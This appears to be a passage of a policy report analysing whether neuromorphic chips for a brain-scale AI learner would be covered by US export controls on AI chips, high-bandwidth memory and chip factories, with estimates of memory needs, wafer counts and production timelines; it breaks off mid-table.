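Some analogue chips could fall under a control unrelated to AI. They need converters to turn analogue signals into digital numbers, and entry 3A001.a.14 covers chips that both convert signals and store or process the results. At a resolution of 8 or 9 bits, the entry applies if any single channel takes more than 1.3 billion samples per second. A neuromorphic chip would normally use many slow converters in parallel, so it could handle a lot of data in total without any one channel reaching the limit.

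### Machines built from many small chips

Entry 4A090 covers a computer only if at least one of its chips exceeds the limits in 3A090. It would cover a server with a single H100, but it does not cover the 35,000-chip SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden. Each SpiNNaker2 chip has a TPP of about 50, although the machine's combined TPP is about 1.75 million, roughly as much as 110 H100s.

In November 2026, BIS created a control based on the combined TPP of many chips. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the total can include several data centres if their operators run them as one. But National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote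 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control covers only chips and computers already listed in 3A090, 4A090 and related entries.

A brain-scale learner that stores one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would need 1,250 H100s to hold it. Those have a combined TPP of almost 20 million, so supplying them for a Chinese company's use abroad would require a licence. The same network would fit on 7.4 million SpiNNaker2 chips with a combined TPP of about 370 million, but supplying those would require no licence under this rule because no single chip is covered.

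A separate rule on supercomputers applies to a wider range of parts. BIS introduced it on October 7, 2022, together with its first controls on advanced AI chips, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters need a licence for many chips and computers, including some that are too slow to fall under 3A090, if they know the items are for a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second.

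Neuromorphic machines do little arithmetic of this kind. If each ARM processor in the Dresden machine did one 32-bit floating-point operation per cycle at 300 MHz, the whole machine would reach about 1.6 petaflops, less than 1% of the limit. Hala Point's neuron cores work with whole numbers, so they would add nothing to its total. A machine with 7.4 million SpiNNaker2 chips would reach about 340 petaflops, but with the chips packed as they are in Dresden, it would fill about 1,700 racks, too many to fit into 1,180 cubic metres.

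An older control on fast computers, 4A003.b, is just as unlikely to apply. It covers digital computers above 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure that counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more.

### The entry for "neural computers"

US export controls on brain-like machines are much older than 3A090. *Category 4*, the computer section of the 2001 Commerce Control List, has an entry for "neural computers" (4A004.b), alongside optical and systolic array computers. Exporting them to many countries required a licence on national security grounds, with an exception for shipments worth up to $5,000.

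The entry is still in force, with the same type of control and the same exception. It now contains the definition. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains that its general glossary, part 772, leaves out any term that appears in only one entry.

The eCFR defines neural computers as computational devices "designed or modified to mimic the behavior of a neuron" or a group of neurons. The definition also requires hardware that can change "the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between many computing components based on previous data.

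Loihi 2 fits most of this definition. Intel modelled it on neurons, and its cores adjust their weights as they run. But the definition also uses the word "numbers", which may mean that a device must be able to change how many connections it has as well as how strong they are. An exporter could argue that Loihi 2 falls outside the entry because it only adjusts weights. BIS could reply that a connection whose weight falls to zero has in effect disappeared, so a chip that can move weights to and from zero also changes the number of connections.

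BrainScaleS-2 may fit the definition better, because researchers have used its embedded processors to replace weak connections with new ones while the chip runs. The definition also doesn't mention digital processing, so analogue chips don't raise the problem here that they raise under 3A090.

Whether the definition covers SpiNNaker2 depends on what counts as a "hardware capability". The chip can change its weights and its wiring, but it does so in software on ordinary processors. If programmability were enough, a GPU running the same learning rule would have the same capability. The GPU would still fall outside the definition because, unlike SpiNNaker2, it wasn't designed to mimic neurons. NorthPole is the clearest exclusion because it can't learn, and so can't change its connections on the basis of previous data.

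If the entry covers a chip, it applies whatever the chip's speed. A single Loihi 2 board for a university in China would then need a licence, because the entry's national security control (NS Column 2) applies to China and the $5,000 exception isn't available for shipments there. The entry also covers components specially designed for neural computers, so selling the chip without a board might not avoid the requirement.

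The same control exists outside the United States. It comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The European Union's list has the same entry number and definition. European rules would normally govern exports to China of SpiNNaker2, which is a European design. The TPP limits, however, are a US measure.

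Another entry, 3A001.a.9, once covered "neural network integrated circuits", but the current list marks it "[Reserved]", meaning it is empty. Its removal weakens the case for applying 4A004.b to a bare chip, because it would be odd for governments to drop neural network chips from the section on chips and still control them through the section on computers. This argument isn't conclusive, though, because 4A004 still refers to specially designed components.

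Since it began controlling AI chips, BIS has added two paragraphs to the entry, 4A004.z.1 and z.2, which place stricter controls on neural, optical and systolic array computers that also meet the limits in 4A090. BIS therefore thought that a neural computer might contain a chip as powerful as a controlled GPU. The additions show that BIS still maintains the entry, but not that it would classify Loihi 2 as a neural computer. Exporters can ask BIS for a ruling on their product, but BIS doesn't normally publish the answers, so a lack of public examples is weak evidence that the entry has fallen out of use.

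A company that wants to sell learning chips in China would be unwise to assume that a low TPP exempts them from export controls. The definition is old and awkward, but on an ordinary reading it fits a chip like Loihi 2 much better than it fits a GPU.

### The presumption for chip factories

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) introduced extra checks for factories that make chips for other companies, and for the companies that package and test chips. A factory may not know how fast a chip made from a customer's design will run, and a customer who wants to evade the controls has a reason to understate its speed.

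Factories and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a if it is made with the 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or if it has non-planar transistors. They must also presume that the chip is for data centres, which removes the exemption for other uses. No one else has to make these presumptions, so a company that exports finished chips can rely on their actual TPP.

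Before November 2026, a factory or packaging company could overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. An approved or authorised designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are outside the limits in 3A090.a.
2. The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed destinations, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
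3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes the same statement about the number of transistors.

For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The text doesn't give a figure for 2028, though BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue. One paragraph of the same note appears to apply the presumption to chips below the limits instead of above them, which contradicts the rest and looks like a drafting mistake.

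Factories can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the largest number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually overestimates the count, so a chip that passes on this basis is safely below the limit. In close cases, the factory can use design software to estimate the number from the chip's layout file.

Approved designers are companies that BIS has listed by name. Until the end of 2026, an unlisted designer can also count as authorised if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and neither it nor its ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed destination. It must also give the factory information about its business, which the factory passes on to BIS. From 2027, the designer must also have applied for approval, and its authorised status ends 180 days after it applies.

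The three digital spiking chips described earlier are all well below the transistor limit. SpiNNaker2 and Darwin3 use a 22-nanometre process with flat transistors, so the presumption doesn't apply to them. It does apply to Loihi 2's process, but the chip has only 2.3 billion transistors. NorthPole, which uses a 12-nanometre process, is closer to the limit but still under it, with about 22 billion.

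Future neuromorphic chips might exceed the 30-billion-transistor limit because of their memory. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so 30 billion transistors can hold at most 625 megabytes. A chip with more SRAM than that couldn't use the routes based on transistor count to overcome the presumption, even if it did no MACs. An approved or authorised designer could still overcome it by stating the chip's TPP. A brain-scale learner with one byte per synapse would need about 160,000 chips with 625 megabytes each, so designers have a strong reason to put more memory on each chip.

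BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, removes some of these ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a destination to which exports of advanced AI chips need a licence. BIS says this lets the government oversee companies there that want to use advanced factories elsewhere.

Small firms could be hit hardest. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based outside Taiwan and the two favoured groups can't qualify as authorised, and Israel is a notable case. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any of these designers that BIS hasn't already approved. An Israeli start-up with a small, slow neuromorphic chip could therefore have trouble getting it out of an advanced foreign factory, even though 3A090 would not cover the same chip when sold by an ordinary exporter.

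The presumption is therefore the part of the AI chip rules most likely to affect neuromorphic chips. It depends on how a chip is made and who designed it, and a low MAC rate helps only if the designer's own figure counts under the rules. A Chinese team can avoid the presumption by using an older process, as Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab did with Darwin3, but each chip then holds less memory and uses more energy.

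### Where exporters need a licence

Before November 2026, the text of 3A090.a required a licence for exports to every country. That requirement came from BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Companies were supposed to comply from May 15. That month, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

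The worldwide requirement then stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, though BIS confirms that the government never enforced it. The November rule formally removed it, effective November 19, 2026. Older copies of 3A090 therefore contain a much wider licence requirement than exporters faced.

The requirement that BIS did enforce covered fewer destinations. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it applied to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most to be used for diverting chips. Shipments to US-headquartered companies in those five countries don't need a licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Holland & Knight says the rule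 also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions between certain preapproved companies.

Law firms' summaries of the rule mention no change to the performance limits in 3A090. BIS removed two licence exceptions that came from the AI Diffusion Rule, including one for chips with low processing performance. That exception applied to chips already covered by 3A090.a, so its removal does not affect a chip like SpiNNaker2.

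Chips that need an export licence can still be exported if officials grant one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how officials decide on applications to export advanced chips, but exporters must still apply. The policy can therefore become stricter or looser without changing which chips the entry covers.

Chips outside all these entries can still need a licence because of who is buying them. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and for most of those in China, the licence requirement covers every item under US export jurisdiction. A US company would need a licence to ship even one neuromorphic chip to these buyers, whatever its TPP. Other rules restrict sales for military use and for weapons of mass destruction.

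## Would such chips avoid the limit on high-bandwidth memory?

A sparse learner running at human speed could probably do without HBM, because it would use each stored weight so rarely that ordinary memory, which China makes in large quantities, could supply the data fast enough. Chips that keep every weight in their own SRAM also need no HBM. But if a brain-scale learner had to store a byte for every synapse, those chips would take up thousands of wafers.

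### Why today's AI depends on HBM

A language model rereads its active weights for every token it generates. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read 70 billion weights of one byte each, so it can generate at most 48 tokens per second for a single user. LPDDR5X, the memory in recent phones and laptops, supplies about 85 gigabytes per second from a fast 64-bit package. At that speed, each token would take 0.8 seconds.

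Batching spreads this reading over many users, but for every token the chip also has to reread the data it stores about each user's text so far. Long conversations therefore need a lot of bandwidth even in a large batch.

HBM is made of DRAM, which is also used for a computer's main memory and stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. Manufacturers stack several DRAM chips, sometimes a dozen or more, and run thousands of vertical connections through them. This is difficult, and three companies make nearly all of the world's supply. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%.

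### What 3A090.c controls

Part c of entry 3A090 covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" (bandwidth divided by package area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A current HBM3E stack supplies about 1,200 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, a density of about 10. Even HBM2, which dates from 2016, reaches about 2.8. The LPDDR5X package in the example reaches about 0.5, and the GDDR7 memory on gaming cards stays below 1.

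The limit in the eCFR covers DRAM chips whether or not they follow the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by using a different design or name. Exporters need a licence to send such memory to China, Macau and other destinations under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster list no change to this limit in the November 2026 rule, and the new control on data centres excludes HBM.

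Part c excludes a package that combines HBM with a processor if the package's "dominant function" is processing. This exclusion makes little difference for a GPU, because its high TPP brings it under the other parts of 3A090. But a neuromorphic processor with a TPP below 1,600 could be packaged with HBM and fall outside every part of 3A090. A foreign company might then be able to sell China a finished neuromorphic chip with HBM, even though a Chinese company could not import the HBM to make the same chip. BIS could object if the package paired a trivial processor with a large amount of memory, since the package's dominant function would arguably be storage. The older entry on neural computers and the restrictions on particular buyers could still apply.

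### Chinese HBM in late 2026

China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, was preparing to produce HBM3E in October 2026. Two people familiar with its plans told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of the chips it made were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One expected limited production within two months, and one said that in tests the memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

The Tribune's *China's CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers* puts CXMT three to five years behind the leading manufacturers and quotes a Counterpoint Research analyst who calls the company's HBM "unproven at scale." CXMT plans to expand production in 2027.

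Huawei already sells a processor card with 112 gigabytes of its own HBM but does not say who makes the memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The same survey finds that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume.

China is stronger in ordinary DRAM than in high-bandwidth memory. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier, with about a tenth of global revenue, and its three factories can each process around 100,000 wafers a month. It sells DDR5, the standard memory for PCs and servers, and LPDDR5X at up to 10,667 million transfers per second, the speed used in the earlier example. A design that worked with ordinary DRAM would avoid the weakest part of China's memory supply.

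### The DRAM limit in the January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule on licence applications does limit total DRAM bandwidth. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China. It now considers an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The total includes HBM and separate memory such as GDDR, so replacing one with the other does not help a chip qualify.

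Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives figures for the two chips BIS names as examples, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is closer to both limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra exceeds the bandwidth limit, at 8,000 gigabytes per second.

To get the easier treatment, a chip under the limits must also already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American orders. The total TPP of the chips shipped to China and Macau can't exceed half the total TPP of the same product that the exporter has shipped to US customers. An independent US laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses to ship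 the same chips to China from a third country.

For a neuromorphic chip, the DRAM limit matters only if another rule already requires a licence. The limit also excludes SRAM, so it doesn't count the roughly 14 terabytes per second that Loihi 2 can read from its own memory, even though that is more than twice the limit.

The government has also restricted chips more directly for their bandwidth. In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that the government required it to get a licence to sell China its H20 chip, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. NVIDIA had designed the H20 to stay below the TPP limits, so a low TPP does not guarantee that a chip with fast memory will escape controls. However, such an order binds only the company that receives it.

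### Bandwidth per byte stored

Dividing a memory's bandwidth by its capacity gives the number of times per second that a processor can read all of it. An H100 can read its memory about 42 times per second, while a sparse network that uses each synapse once a second needs only one full read per second. The number of bytes per synapse doesn't affect this comparison, because using more bytes increases storage and traffic in the same proportion.

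The table uses peak speeds. The LPDDR5X row is for one 24-gigabit chip with its own 16-bit connection, and the flash row is for a fast solid-state drive.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, HBM | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 42 |
| MI325X, HBM | 256 GB | 6,000 GB/s | 23 |
| RTX 4090, GDDR | 24 GB | about 1,000 GB/s | 42 |
| LPDDR5X chip | 3 GB | 21 GB/s | 7 |
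| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 64 GB/s | 1 |
| SpiNNaker2, LPDDR4 | 8 GB | 6.4 GB/s | 0.8 |
| Flash drive | 4,000 GB | 14 GB/s | 0.0035 |

At peak speed, LPDDR5X would have more than enough bandwidth for a network that used each synapse once a second, and DDR5 would have just enough. If neurons fired once every ten seconds, the low end of the usual estimates for the cortex, even SpiNNaker2's memory would be fast enough. Flash would take almost five minutes to read everything once, so it could hold knowledge that a learner rarely used, but not its working weights.

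The smallest of the earlier memory estimates, Byrnes's 12.5 gigabytes, fits in the GDDR of an RTX 4090, so even a GPU doesn't need HBM to hold it.

Real machines fall short of peak speed and have to do more than read. A fuller estimate is:

full reads per second = uses per synapse per second × speed relative to real time × transfers per use ÷ share of peak bandwidth reached

A network with fixed weights transfers each weight once per use, and a network that also writes new weights transfers each one twice. Storing a trace of recent activity beside each weight doubles both the capacity and the traffic needed, so the required number of full reads of the memory stays the same.

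| Uses per synapse per second | Speed | Learning | Share of peak reached | Full reads needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | real time | no | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | real time | yes | 100% | 2 |
| 0.1 | real time | yes | 10% | 2 |
| 1 | real time | yes | 10% | 20 |
| 1 | 10 times real time | yes | 10% | 200 |

LPDDR5X is fast enough in the first three cases. In the fourth, a designer could use HBM or buy three times as much LPDDR5X as the weights require and leave most of it empty. In the last case, even HBM is too slow, and the learner would need about five times as many H100s as it takes to hold the weights. A group that wanted an AI to think or learn ten times faster than a person would therefore have a much stronger reason to seek HBM.

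The share of peak bandwidth is the most uncertain number. At 1%, the low end of the estimate in *The Dimensionality Gap*, even a learner running in real time would need 200 full reads per second at one use per synapse.

This share depends heavily on wiring. Suppose 100 trillion one-byte weights are spread over 4,000 processors, and each neuron has 1,160 targets chosen at random. Its targets lie on about 1,000 processors, each of which fetches only one or two weights when the neuron fires. LPDDR5X delivers at least 32 bytes at a time, so about 96% of the data fetched would be useless. If the same targets were on only ten processors, each would fetch 116 consecutive weights and waste less than 10% of the data. Opening a new row of memory for each read would add some delay in both cases.

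A designer could instead store all of each neuron's weights together. Reads would then be efficient even with random wiring, but the processor would have to send the weights themselves to all the neuron's targets, which would greatly increase traffic between chips.

The supply of ordinary DRAM would not be a serious obstacle. Storing 100 terabytes takes about 33,000 LPDDR5X chips of the size in the table. If each wafer yielded 600 usable chips, they would fill about 56 wafers, or 0.02% of what CXMT's three factories can process in a month. The same capacity in HBM3E would take about 2,800 stacks of twelve chips.

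### Storing everything on the chip

SRAM provides all the bandwidth a sparse network could need, so the obstacle is its area. A commonly cited figure for TSMC's 5-nanometre process is 0.021 square micrometres per bit. At that size, 100 billion bits, Byrnes's original estimate for the cortex, would need 2,100 square millimetres of cells, about two and a half times the area of the largest chip that factories can normally print in one piece. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the cells would cover about 240 standard 300-millimetre wafers.

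Those figures leave out the circuits for reading the memory, the processors, the routers and any space between them. Existing chips give a better idea of the total area. The table shows the numbers of chips calculated earlier multiplied by the area of each chip.

| Amount stored | SRAM cells alone, 5 nm | Loihi 2 chips | SpiNNaker2 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion bits | 0.03 wafers | 0.3 wafers | 1.3 wafers |
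| 100 trillion bytes | 240 wafers | 2,600 wafers | 10,700 wafers |

All these figures assume that every part of the wafer is usable. Defects and wasted space at the edges would raise them.

SRAM designs would therefore escape the HBM limit for a learner as compact as Byrnes first suggested, which would need less than two wafers of silicon even with SpiNNaker2's older process. For a learner that stores every synapse, they would still escape the regulation, but they would replace about 56 wafers of DRAM with 2,600 wafers of advanced logic chips, so anyone who could get either would be better off with DRAM.

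The gap comes from the memory cells as well as the surrounding circuits. A DRAM cell has one transistor and a capacitor instead of an SRAM cell's six transistors. TechInsights, an analysis firm, measured the smallest features in one generation of CXMT's DRAM at a half-pitch of 14.8 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware. In the usual DRAM layout, a cell takes up about six times the square of that length, or roughly 0.0013 square micrometres, which is a sixteenth of the SRAM cell's area.

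Newer manufacturing processes won't close the gap soon. SRAM cells in TSMC's main 3-nanometre process are generally reported to be about the same size as in its 5-nanometre process, even though logic circuits shrank considerably.

### What would replace the dependence on HBM

A design that packs as much SRAM as possible onto each chip depends on advanced logic factories. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have most of the world's advanced logic capacity, and the foundry rules described earlier make it difficult for Chinese designers to use it. Such a design would avoid the US limit on high-bandwidth memory but be more exposed to the foundry rules.

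China would depend far less on foreign foundries for chips made on older processes, because its own foundries already run processes in the same general class as the 22-nanometre one used for SpiNNaker2 and Darwin3. But an SRAM cell at 22 nanometres takes up about five times the area of one at 5 nanometres, so a learner that kept every synapse in SRAM would need a huge number of chips.

Combining an older logic process with ordinary DRAM would reduce that number sharply. The weights take up most of the memory, but adding them to the neurons' running totals requires the most scattered memory access. At four bytes each, the totals for 86 billion neurons would need 344 gigabytes, about 0.3% of the space for the weights, so a chip could keep its totals in SRAM and its weights in DRAM.

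SpiNNaker2 chips can connect to LPDDR4 memory, which makes such an arrangement possible. At 150,000 neurons per chip, a brain-scale network would need about 570,000 chips, compared with 7.4 million if every weight were held in SRAM. Each chip would have to keep about 175 megabytes of weights in LPDDR4, and at peak bandwidth it could read all of them 37 times a second. It could therefore handle learning with each synapse used once a second, even if scattered access cut its bandwidth to 10% of the peak.

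With every core busy, the chips would draw about 240 kilowatts, not counting the external memory or the links between chips. That is roughly a quarter of the power of the 1,250 H100s needed to hold the same network. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the links can carry the spikes and the software can keep the weights in external memory, which the software can't yet do. But the design doesn't require HBM or an advanced logic process.

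### DRAM bonded to the processor

Manufacturers can also bond a layer of DRAM directly onto a processor. Data then travels a very short distance through many small connections, which gives high bandwidth and uses little energy. PieceMakers, a memory designer, is pursuing this approach, and Tom's Hardware lists it alongside LPDDR5X as a way for some AI chips to avoid using HBM. Bonded DRAM is much less common than HBM or ordinary DRAM.

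Heat is one obstacle to stacking memory on a processor, because DRAM loses its charge faster as it warms up and has to be refreshed more often. This makes it hard to put memory on top of a GPU that draws 700 watts. SpiNNaker2 draws less than half a watt in the standard test with every core running, so neuromorphic chips may suit stacked memory better than GPUs do.

Bonded DRAM could also stay below the limit in 3A090.c. The limit is based on bandwidth per square millimetre, and HBM exceeds it by stacking many layers on a small area. A 3-gigabyte layer that covered 100 square millimetres could supply almost 200 gigabytes per second without exceeding the limit, enough to read its whole contents about 65 times a second. A 36-gigabyte HBM3E stack can be read in full only about 33 times a second. For a sparse learner, memory below the limit could therefore be better than memory above it, though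 it would take twelve of these layers to match the capacity of one stack.

A supplier would need a licence under 3A090.c to sell faster DRAM layers to China. But once the memory was part of a finished chip whose main function was processing, the exclusion described earlier would apply.

### Resistive memory

Resistive memory stores information as the electrical resistance of a material, which a pulse of current can change. Manufacturers can build it in the wiring layers above a chip's transistors. It keeps its contents without power, so it would avoid the constant power draw that makes SRAM so inefficient for a network that is nearly always inactive.

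It can also do the arithmetic where it stores the weights, like the analogue in-memory processors mentioned earlier. The current through each cell is proportional to the input voltage multiplied by the cell's conductance, which represents the weight. The result is approximate because the cells vary and their resistance drifts over time.

Resistive memory is still far from the capacity a brain-scale learner would need. Foundries offer small amounts of it for products such as microcontrollers. In 2022, Weier Wan and colleagues presented NeuRRAM, a research chip that ran several kinds of neural network on about 3 million resistive cells. Intel sold a related memory, Optane, in much larger capacities from 2017, but announced in 2022 that it would end the business.

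Wear is a particular problem for a brain-like learner. Many resistive cells fail after between ten thousand and a few million changes. If a learner rewrote each weight once a second, a cell that could survive a million changes would last less than 12 days. A designer could add up small changes in SRAM and write to the resistive cell only when the total was large enough, but every weight with a pending change would then take up SRAM. Resistive memory is much better suited to running a network that has finished learning.

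## How soon could such chips be made in quantity, and could the rules reach them?

A well-funded company with a proven brain-like algorithm could probably put a new neuromorphic chip into large-scale use within one to three years, and might need only about a year with an existing design. BIS took just over a year to correct its first limits on AI chips. A limit on memory, speed or size that covered today's neuromorphic chips would often cover phones or gaming PCs too, so rules aimed at particular chips or uses look more practical.

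### How long earlier chips took

Google designed, built and deployed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained neural networks, in an unusually short 15 months, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) describe in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Google had discussed special chips since 2006 but saw little reason to build one, because the few programs that needed them could use its data centres' spare capacity. It began the project after calculating in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, those data centres would have to double. To save time, its engineers made the TPU a card that plugged into existing servers and left out support for sparse networks.

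Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, say that it usually takes two to three years to design, make and deploy a chip like the TPU. Neuromorphic projects have taken longer.

| Chip | Work began | First chips | Large deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 2013 | by 2015 | 2015 |
| Loihi and Loihi 2 | not public | 2017 and 2021 | 768 Loihi chips in 2020; 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in 2024 |
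| SpiNNaker2 | 2013 | 2021 | 35,000 chips by 2026 |

The Loihi machine of 2020 was Pohoiki Springs, according to ZDNET's *Intel's Hala Point, the world's largest neuromorphic computer, has 1.15 billion neurons*. Mayr (2019), in *SpiNNaker 2*, gives the starting date for SpiNNaker2, and *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) gives the date of its first chips. The first SpiNNaker was also slow to build. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) describes its full machine of 57,600 chips as still planned. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) reports a million processors running in ten racks at Manchester by January 2019.

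These dates probably reflect budgets more than the difficulty of making the chips. Universities developed SpiNNaker2 with public research money, and no customer needed it urgently. A company with a valuable algorithm would work more like Google in 2013.

It could also skip most of the design work by ordering more of an existing chip. The earlier design, which keeps a brain-scale learner's weights in ordinary DRAM, needs about 570,000 SpiNNaker2 chips, or roughly 820 wafers at about 690 chips per wafer. Wafers on processes of this class commonly cost about $3,000 each, so the silicon would cost around $2.5 million before packaging, circuit boards and memory. A factory usually takes about three months to process a wafer, and packaging and assembly might take another six months.

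Software could easily take longer. The Dresden team was still writing the programs for large networks in July 2026, five years after the chip's release. Wei Rong (2026), in *WRC2026*, reports a similar view from Yang Yuxin of the Chinese chip company Black Sesame, who spoke on a panel at the World Robot Conference. Yang expected brain-like chips to reach acceptable performance and cost in three to five years, and fuller commercial use to take five to eight years because software would mature more slowly. He was forecasting ordinary progress in robotics, and a breakthrough in algorithms could attract enough money to shorten those timelines.

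### How few exist

The largest neuromorphic machines contain fewer than 100,000 chips in total. More than half are in the first SpiNNaker machine. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) reports that these chips have 18 cores each and are made on a 130-nanometre process. Companies also sell small neuromorphic chips for sensors, but there appears to be no public count of them. By comparison, the analysis firm TechInsights estimated that NVIDIA shipped about 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023.

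The difference in capacity is just as large. Scholze and colleagues put the maximum for a SpiNNaker2 chip at about 1.8 billion synaptic operations per second, so the 35,000 chips in Dresden could do about 63 trillion. Intel (2024) lists 380 trillion for Hala Point. Together the two machines match about 660 H100s running at full memory bandwidth, or perhaps 5,500 running at about 12% of it, the level sparse programs have reached in practice. The Dresden machine has about 480 gigabytes of usable on-chip memory, the same as the HBM of six H100s.

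### Would a developer need them?

Someone with a promising brain-like algorithm would almost certainly try it first on GPUs. Google's engineers also stayed with existing hardware when they considered special chips, because their spare computers cost nothing extra and, as they put it, "it's hard to improve on free." Even after deciding to build the TPU, Google bought ordinary GPUs to train its networks.

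The energy savings measured so far for learning wouldn't change that choice. Scholze and colleagues report that in one test of event-based backpropagation, SpiNNaker2 used 31% of the energy an RTX 4070 used for each training step. In a test of e-prop, the more brain-like rule, SpiNNaker2 used an eighth of the energy of an NVIDIA V100, after an adjustment for how much of each device the task used, but it was much slower. A researcher who wants to find out whether an algorithm works would usually prefer the faster machine and the familiar software.

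Investment in chips could grow very quickly once the algorithm was shown to work. Jouppi and colleagues (2026) report that within four months of Google's announcement of the TPU in May 2016, Intel had spent billions of dollars on two start-ups that made chips for neural networks. Over 18 months, investors put $1.5 billion into 45 such companies. Google's TPU machines grew from 256 chips each in 2017 to 9,216 each in 2025.

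A proven algorithm would also remove much of a designer's risk. Google could keep the same basic TPU design while the popular types of network changed several times, because they all relied on dense matrix multiplication. Brain-like algorithms differ much more in the hardware they need, so a designer who starts before one succeeds may build the wrong chip.

Neuromorphic chips would therefore matter most after the first demonstration, when companies wanted to run many copies cheaply or couldn't buy enough GPUs. If the developer published the result, governments would have a year or more before large numbers of new chips arrived. If the developer kept it secret, the first visible sign might be an unusually large order placed with a chip factory.

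### What happened after the 2022 limits

BIS has already had to replace one set of limits on AI chips. The rule of October 7, 2022 covered a chip only if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800. By November, NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the same arithmetic speed but links that carried 400 gigabytes per second, so the rule did not cover it.

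In *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, Gupta and Reddie (2023) point out another gap, closer to the neuromorphic case. Cerebras's WSE-2 is a chip the size of a whole wafer, with 40 gigabytes of SRAM. Because so much fits on it, it has little need for fast links to other chips, and Gupta and Reddie say it fell below the limits.

Companies also complained that they couldn't calculate a chip's score, because the rule didn't define an "operation" and the industry had no standard definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) agreed, and its revised rule replaced the score with TPP and the link-speed test with performance density. BIS published the new rule on October 25, 2023, after receiving 43 comments on 78 topics and consulting its technical advisers. Most of it took effect on November 17, just over 13 months after the first rule. NVIDIA could therefore sell the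 A800 to China without a licence for about a year.

NVIDIA responded to the revised rule as it had to the first one, by reducing what the rule measured and keeping as much as it could of everything else. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists NVIDIA's H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D among the chips that companies cut down for China by disabling links or processing cores. The H20 was far slower at arithmetic than an H100 but had more memory bandwidth, about 4 terabytes per second. The government did not require a licence for it until 17 months after the revised rule took effect.

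The new limits also covered products that BIS probably did not intend to cover. CSET found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors exceeded the limits because Intel had added units for multiplying matrices. CSET expected chip companies to disable those units. Intel had already disabled a feature for processing several numbers at once on some of its 2021 desktop processors, first in software and later by altering the chips.

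### Other technical limits

BIS could add limits on other properties that matter more to a sparse learner. The table compares two neuromorphic chips with an H100 and with consumer products. The figures for consumer products are approximate, and so is the H100's bandwidth, which includes its on-chip memory.

| Measure | SpiNNaker2 | Loihi 2 | H100 | Consumer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
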